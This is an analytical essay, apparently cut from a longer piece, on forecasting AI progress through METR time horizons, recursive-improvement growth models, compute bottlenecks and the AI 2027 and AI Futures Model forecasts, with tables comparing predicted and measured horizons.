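Some forecasters argue that horizons must eventually grow super-exponentially, because a system that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite one. Whether this is right depends on what "match" means. In METR's method, the log-odds that a model completes a task of length t are

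a − b · log2 t,

where b is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling of length. The 50% horizon is the length at which this is zero, so log2 h = a/b. For a model with any skill at all, that becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would make the model as likely to finish a ten-year project as a ten-minute one. People don't meet that standard either. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the curve for the people METR tested gives them a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks and, if extrapolated, about 3% on month-long ones.

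The article therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those people. If their curve has the values a′ and b′, the two curves cross at

log2 t = (a − a′)/(b − b′).

The horizon measured against the human baseline becomes infinite when b falls to b′, provided a is already higher than a′, as it is for recent models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but outperformed the human baseline on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months by this measure, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A statistical comparison strongly favoured a hyperbola for the new measure and slightly favoured an exponential for the old one, although the result was sensitive to which models were included.

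The infinite-horizon argument works well for a horizon measured relative to people, but badly for the one METR publishes. Even an infinite relative horizon can mean little. In the relative-horizon analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope, which would make its relative horizon unlimited, or nearly so, even though its 50% horizon was less than five hours. METR considers its human success rates a weak baseline because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could really complete 80% of the 16-hour tasks, the hyperbola would reach infinity in April 2027 instead of September 2026.

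Even at a fixed success rate, an infinite horizon might mean only that a system never failed at well-specified, checkable programming. The system might still be unable to run a company or judge which programs are worth writing.

Even a small error rate can also keep a horizon finite. If a system has a 0.1% chance per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from, its 50% horizon is about 690 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if developers kept halving it at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially but never become infinite.

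Forecasters who expect acceleration reply that someone who can plan and correct a six-month project can usually manage a year-long one. In the spline's terms, difficulty would level off as tasks got longer. If each doubling of length added 10% less difficulty than the one before, steady progress in ability would take the horizon to infinity along the same curve as in *AI 2027*. Horizons could plausibly accelerate for this reason without ability accelerating.

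The argument also doesn't establish when doubling times have to start shrinking. A working life is about 80,000 hours, which is 11.5 doublings above the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, an ordinary exponential would reach 80,000 hours in about three and a half years. Growth could therefore stay exponential up to the longest task that one person could complete.

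### Benchmarks and the workplace

Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style time horizons to compare benchmark extrapolations with the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. By this estimate, the best models on 1 September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

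The workplace figures come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's results. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

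These percentages allow a rough check. The results in the next table come from drawing a success curve like METR's through each month's two results, with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
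| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row is the least certain because it lies far outside the range of the two results. But its 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and it supports the claim that the length of tasks AI can do very reliably is growing slowly. Task length grew much faster in the other rows. At 50% success it more than doubled in seven months, and at 35% it grew almost as fast as METR's horizons.

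Naam's benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is less secure because it is an extrapolation. METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, which at the usual ratio means about five to seven hours at 80%. Naam's figure is several times higher than that, although METR's November tasks were also harder than its old ones. The 133-fold gap also compares the industry's best model with the work of agents at another company, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record on 1 September. For the models that OpenAI and Google were using, Naam's ratios are 33 and 41. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

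Even a 12-fold gap needs explaining, and part of the explanation supports Naam. Colleagues would often send back work that passes a benchmark. METR (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects. The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 solutions that researchers reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

Other differences make the gap look larger than it is. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume experienced researchers, who work faster, they would give a shorter time for the same task. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI used AI models to judge how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI, and warned that such judgments are imperfect.

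The average success rate also depends on the mix of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers start giving agents more of these coding tasks, the average will fall even if the agents have not become worse. OpenAI and Google both still rely heavily on people. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development", and Google found no significant acceleration in its AI research process as a whole.

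The strongest reply to Naam is that a lower level doesn't imply a different curve. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it has found similar exponential trends at different levels in several fields. These trends are roughly parallel lines on a logarithmic plot, so a gap in level amounts to a delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 12-fold gap is a delay of 13 months, and a 133-fold gap is about two years.

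This reply fails if the workplace line is much flatter, as it seems to be at 80% success. Naam's critics have suggested that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them depended on missing data or had no solution, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon would then stay short for a long time even if agents improved quickly on the solvable tasks. Asking skilled people to attempt the short tasks that agents failed would show whether the failures were due to the agents or the tasks.

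## What could keep AI progress accelerating, and what could stop it?

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas, and better AI can do more of this work. If this work leads to still better AI, the result is a feedback loop. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that if a machine were more capable than any person, it could design even better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". A weaker version of this loop already operates, with people still doing much of the research. But a feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas.

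In a second loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers, though Anthropic's growing share of the total explains much of the increase in the growth rate. This loop is slower than one in which AI improves the software on existing chips, because factories and power stations take years to build.

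### More researchers against harder ideas

Many recent models of the research loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for software efficiency, so if A doubles, developers need half as much computation for the same result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much extra researchers help, given that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

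Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles, so growth is sub-exponential. Jones's explanation for steady growth was that the number of researchers had itself grown exponentially. The growth rate of A stays constant when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that

(growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L) = λ/β.

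Now suppose that AI does all the research. More efficient software lets a fixed amount of computing power, C, run more AI researchers, so L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

This is the power-law growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is super-exponential if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and sub-exponential if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows the growth rate by a factor of 2^β.

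If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each takes 7% more time. In the first case, the doubling time halves after ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency. A loop near the balance point would therefore look like an ordinary exponential for a long time.

Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. Increasing A adds more AI researchers but doesn't make them better. AI systems could also do research that makes their successors more capable, so the loop may be stronger than the equation implies.

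### Recent estimates of the balance

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the return to research as λ/β and estimates it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A return of 1 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had earlier estimated 0.95 for OpenAI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which implies a return above 1.

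The data are too poor to show whether the true return is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the basic training of the largest models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort tripled each year, the return would be 0.8 at the low estimate and 2.1 at the high one. AI companies have published little about how much computation they have used to train models since 2024, or how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

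Assuming that L = C · A also means assuming that AI can replace every human researcher, which it cannot yet do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers: the return to research, the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, and the ECI points gained per unit of growth in efficiency. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

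The first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

Progress so far falls short of this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. They add that the gain per point has probably been rising.

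According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models by November. That gain over the same 16 points would almost exactly reach the threshold. However, the internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the gain per point. Research also depends on experiments, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity. And people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

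### Why twice the progress may take ten times the labour

Cotra used METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled to calculate how much extra research labour AI would have to supply to produce that doubling.

The calculation first separates software from computing power. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. If algorithms supply half of the growth and training computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

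1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.

If algorithms supply two thirds of the growth, it is enough for them to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold. Those rates would require algorithms to improve 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast.

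Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, and that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If AI increases only the labour, doubling the speed requires four times as much labour, and tripling the speed requires nine times as much.

The last step takes into account that ideas get harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. At the new pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra concludes that after several months of faster progress, labour may need to increase about tenfold, although the figure could be much larger or smaller.

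That would be like each researcher doing ten days of work in a day. A team of ten would achieve less than one such researcher, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour has a weight of about two thirds at OpenAI. With that weight, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes three to five times as much labour, compared with eight to 27 times as much if the weight is one third. Both ranges leave out the extra labour needed if new ideas become harder to find.

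Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that staff report. But the ranges are so wide that the agreement could be a coincidence. The calculation also relies on METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up. If reinforcement learning or larger models were the main cause, Anthropic would have needed much less extra labour.

### Which links in the loop look stronger

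Even if AI supplied ten times the labour today, progress might not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep speeding up with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for continuing acceleration.

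For the second question, Davidson divides the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

The evidence from 2026 strengthened the first link most. A moderate rise in ECI scores produced a large increase in labour, much larger than Davidson had expected.

It strengthened the second link less. Some economists had argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. The pace of progress has since roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the strictest versions of that view. But the shortage could still become serious later, which Davidson had always found more plausible.

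The third link looks slightly stronger, because methods such as reinforcement learning produced more progress for the same effort. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link instead, since progress did become faster. The argument is weaker if reinforcement learning gave a one-time lift, because the unusually large gains from research effort may not continue in the next round of the loop.

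Davidson thinks AI progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation of AI research, but expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't. Lifland and colleagues are more confident and expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree in a similar way in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives a probability of about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

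### How long each round takes

In Jones's equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. The time this takes, called the generation time, can be seconds when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions, months when developers train a new model, and decades when engineers develop a new way of making chips.

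Suppose each round takes a month and squares the previous level of capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16 and then 256 in the first three months. After a year it is a number with more than 1,200 digits, but it is still finite. By any date, the loop has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, so rounds of fixed length cannot produce a singularity, however large the gain per round.

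A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shrink towards zero, and fast enough that their total length is finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the first hundred take about five years and the first million about 14, but the total grows without limit. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the total length of the rounds is finite and capability grows without limit as the rounds continue. Capability can grow without limit even if the gain from each round is very small.

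The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the new chips and work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff's example leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and the time it takes to build chip factories. Suppose instead that no round can be shorter than three months. The first four rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months as before, and every later round takes 3 months. At year 4, when the original example reaches infinity, the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start, and at year 5 they are 512 times as fast. Growth is exponential again, but with a doubling time of three months.

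Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds are as short as possible, growth becomes exponential again at machine speed, if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling, which could come from chips, training data or the basic design of the models. Genewein and colleagues also expect practical obstacles to turn such growth into an S-curve, but they say nobody knows at what point this will happen.

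Training time may set the minimum length of a round. If efficiency doubles and the number of chips stays fixed, developers can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but not both. Improving the software around an existing model is much faster, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Doubling times can shrink towards zero even when every generation of AI takes equally long to develop. This would happen, for example, if capability squared each month. So even very fast growth in METR's time horizons cannot show whether a singularity is possible. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

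### When experiments become the bottleneck

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on faster progress. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power, so a lot of extra labour would not speed up progress enormously.

How serious this limit is depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

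R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is research effort, L is labour, E is the computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cotra's square root. The table shows how much research effort increases if labour grows and computing power for experiments stays the same.

| How easily labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
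|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | No limit |
| Cotra's assumption (ρ near 0) | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| With difficulty (ρ = −0.5) | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 4-fold |
| Hardly at all (ρ = −1) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |

If Anthropic's researchers have about ten times as much labour available, and its algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, both middle rows fit reasonably well. But research can keep speeding up in one, while in the other it can reach only four times its original speed. Davidson can therefore reject the strictest bottleneck and still expect a weaker one to matter later.

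Data from before the speed-up do not settle whether labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing power in the paper's basic model, but not in a second model that accounted for the continuing growth of the largest AI models.

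The two results reflect different views of how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, better software lets the same chips run more of them. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the biggest ones, each experiment needs more computing power as models grow, so a fixed number of chips can run fewer.

Even without a hard limit, a fixed number of experiments makes acceleration harder. Under Cotra's assumption, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%. Growth is then super-exponential only if λ/2 is greater than β, so the return to research must be above 2 rather than 1. If better software also reduces the resources each experiment needs, the required return is lower, and it falls back to 1 if those resources halve each time A doubles.

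Some progress in algorithms may also require larger training runs. According to a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for basic training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some new methods may therefore help only when developers use more computation. In that case, researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better algorithms but gain less and less from them.

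AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Further improvements to the cheaper process then make almost no difference. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that later fade, especially if AI is mainly good at improvements that are easy to check.

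Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and bottlenecks could still appear after that year. In a July research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham reached a similar view from theory. They considered several reasons why acceleration might fizzle out, found none of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

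### If growth in computing power slows

All these limits would matter more if the supply of computing power grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's equation with experiments in place of labour. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better algorithms.

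Time horizons and computing power had both grown at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the model, this implies that

growth rate of the time horizon = c · growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. In both families, each tenfold increase in training computation lengthened the horizon by roughly the same factor, nearly three. The gains were somewhat smaller for the largest models, and they did not consider the test decisive.

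The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. AI would then reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

The assumption that time horizons would grow steadily soon proved wrong. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year on METR's original trend, but *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at tenfold a year in early 2026, and METR's November figure is also about tenfold.

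The link between horizons and computing power has also weakened. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. If METR is right that AI labour explains most of the speed-up, experiments are not the only input that matters, contrary to what Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their model. They had said that this assumption was open to dispute, and that their model would stop applying if AI research began to accelerate through software alone.

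The predicted delay for a one-month horizon now looks much too long. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above the 27 hours METR reported in November. Even if horizons returned to doubling every seven months, they would reach 167 hours around mid-2028, near the start of the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power. Longer horizons and higher success rates could still face long delays. The old relationship might also return if reinforcement learning caused only a temporary burst.

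Shortages of electricity and capital, among other things, could slow growth in computing power, and so could political opposition. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

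Whitfill and colleagues also calculated that if human researchers contributed to progress and their numbers kept growing at the usual rate, halving the growth of computing power would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems now do much more of the research, the slowdown could be smaller still. But these systems also run on chips, so a shortage of computing power would limit both the number of them doing research and the experiments they could run.

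## How much does a forecast change with the curve chosen?

A work year is 2,000 hours, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, so the longest would have to double log2(2,000/27) = 6.2 times to reach a work year. The table shows how long this would take on four growth curves, and how long it would take to reach a working month of 167 hours and a working life of 80,000 hours.

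| Curve | Working month | Work year | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months | 81 months |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% longer | 10 months | 29 months | 72 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months | 42 months |
| First doubling in 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter | 9 months | 17 months | 25 months |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions. The accelerating curve in the bottom row reaches infinity after 36 months, in November 2029. By then, a horizon that doubled every seven months would be about 950 hours, less than half a work year.

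For near targets, the starting pace matters much more than the shape of the curve. The three curves that start with a doubling time of 3.6 months reach a working month within two months of one another, while the exponential with a seven-month doubling time takes about twice as long. The same three curves reach the more distant target of a working life almost four years apart.

Errors in the starting point also shift the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler found a 2.3-fold uncertainty in METR's horizons, which equals 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large moves every date by more than four months. For a work-year horizon, this is almost as large as the five-month difference between steady and accelerating growth.

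### Three options in *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady exponential growth, 45% to the super-exponential 10% rule and 10% to a sub-exponential version in which each doubling took 10% longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%.

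They disagreed much more about how long the horizon had to be. Jurkovic's median was one and a half working months. Lifland's was ten years, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people METR timed were not the best engineers. The next table applies the three options to both targets, using the median doubling time.

| Horizon needed | Sub-exponential | Exponential | Super-exponential |
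|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 71 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 166 months | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's target horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the exponential curve, but only eight months longer on the super-exponential curve. The horizon a superhuman coder requires therefore has little effect on a super-exponential forecast, but a forecaster who chooses the exponential curve has to get it roughly right.

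The published forecast then added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, so even its "exponential" option accelerated in calendar time. With Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 under the super-exponential option and in September 2028 under the exponential option. The research speed-up shrank the gap between the curves from three years to 20 months because it shortened the slower path more.

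### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released the *AI Futures Model* at the end of 2025. The model replaces the three options with a single parameter, d, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes.

The model measures the difficulty of a doubling by how many powers of ten effective compute must grow. If the first doubling requires τ, the second requires dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. Growth is exponential in this sense if d = 1, super-exponential if d is below 1 and sub-exponential if it is above 1. The default d is 0.92, slightly closer to exponential than the 0.9 in *AI 2027*.

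Because the formula uses effective compute instead of time, the model can include either of two kinds of acceleration without the other. Long tasks may become easier to master, which d describes. AI may also help improve the algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

Small changes in d can shift the forecast by years. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With faster assumptions chosen to match 2027 dates, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

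The effect builds up over many doublings. At d = 0.92, six doublings take 4.9τ instead of 6τ, but 16 doublings take only 9.2τ instead of 16τ. The model also assumes that growth in computing power and staff will slow. A company that needs more effective compute therefore has to gain much of it after growth has slowed, and also waits longer for AI that can take over the research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, calculated that switching from super-exponential to exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the date was 2030. So a forecaster who believed the recent pace would last could reject super-exponential growth and still expect nearly the same date.

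Thomas Kwa, who led the original time horizon study, criticises this dependence on d in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found that changing d alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and he considered time horizons too poorly defined to determine the value of d.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. The share of AI research that AI can automate, f, follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Going from f = 50% to f = 99% raises the odds, f/(1 − f), from 1 to 99, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of

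99^(1/v),

where v measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, without any super-exponential growth in time horizons.

This removes the dependence on d but introduces another uncertain number. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the required growth in effective compute could be from 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. But researchers can estimate v by measuring how much AI speeds up real work, whereas measuring d requires reliable time horizons for very long tasks.

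### Was the acceleration in the data?

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the *AI 2027* forecast. The main objection was that *AI 2027* assumed the super-exponential curve instead of finding it in data. According to the critique, it gave almost half of the probability to one formula, without explaining why each doubling should take 10% less time or allowing for uncertainty in that figure.

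To show how weakly the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two super-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's time horizons. Both fitted the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another objection was that the curve reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whether the first horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Lifland and colleagues replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, a system with a much shorter horizon should start with a longer doubling time. This answers the objection, but it also means that the date depends heavily on measuring the current doubling time correctly.

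In response to the main objection, they agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and said their reasons were conceptual. One was that AI systems far better than people would have an infinite horizon relative to them. The other was that the skills needed for long projects carry over between projects. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs between fields, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take getting better at planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes, which are useful in every long project.

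Cotra makes a related argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Splitting the debugging of one failing test among several people doesn't help, but a team can easily divide up a month-long software project. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

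Progress could also plausibly slow as tasks get longer. Titotal pointed out that AI models learn from examples, and that the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. An amateur might manage a week's work by following instructions, but a year-long project usually requires experience.

Existing measurements cannot test the conceptual argument well. Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings from personal experience of coding, and these estimates show strong acceleration only once tasks take weeks to months, whereas the *AI 2027* formula accelerates from the first doubling. METR's longest measured horizon is still less than one 40-hour week, so even if Lifland is right, most of the acceleration would not yet be visible.

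Titotal was right that the shape of the curve came from judgment, so the *AI 2027* dates were not a straightforward extrapolation of METR's data. Readers could easily have missed this. A steady exponential isn't a neutral choice either, since it also assumes something about tasks longer than anyone has tested.

The critique also found a coding error. The speed-up from AI research assistance was meant to be 1.87-fold halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code made it 3.06-fold. Fixing this made the median date about nine months later. Together, this and other corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. That 27-month shift is larger than the 20-month difference between the exponential and super-exponential options.

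The new model moved the date back further, to December 2031 with median settings, almost five years later than the original super-exponential forecast of January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the delay to smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated, and about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiments, and revised parameter estimates.

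### How the forecasts have done

The table compares earlier forecasts with METR's measurements. The *AI 2027* rows leave out the extra speed-up from AI research, which would make the predicted horizons longer.

| Forecast | Date | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, each doubling 10% shorter (80% success) | August 2025 | 33 minutes | 25 minutes | Original |
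| *AI 2027*, each doubling 10% shorter (80% success) | November 2026 | 12 hours | about 5–7 hours | November 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, steady 4.5-month doubling (80% success) | November 2026 | 5.4 hours | about 5–7 hours | November 2026 |
| METR's seven-month doubling (50% success) | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours | Original |
| METR's seven-month doubling (50% success) | November 2026 | 7 hours | 27 hours | November 2026 |
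| Cotra (50% success) | End of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | November 2026 |

The 80% figures for November 2026 are estimates based on the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons.

METR's original exponential looked better than the accelerating curve in 2025. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August was somewhat above METR's trend, while its 80% horizon was below the *AI 2027* curve. A commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best model had about 75%. ryan_greenblatt had thought very fast progress might bring eight-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

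The four-hour horizon that critics of *AI 2027* expected for the end of 2025 appears to come from a graph published with the scenario. When Titotal asked about the graph, Lifland confirmed that the forecasting model had not produced it. The graph showed an especially fast path, on which each doubling was 15% easier than the last. The 10% rule by itself gives only 65 minutes for the end of 2025, compared with 60 minutes for steady growth at the same starting pace. The AI Futures Project still found that actual 80% horizons were shorter than its median settings had implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the five-year delay in its new forecast.

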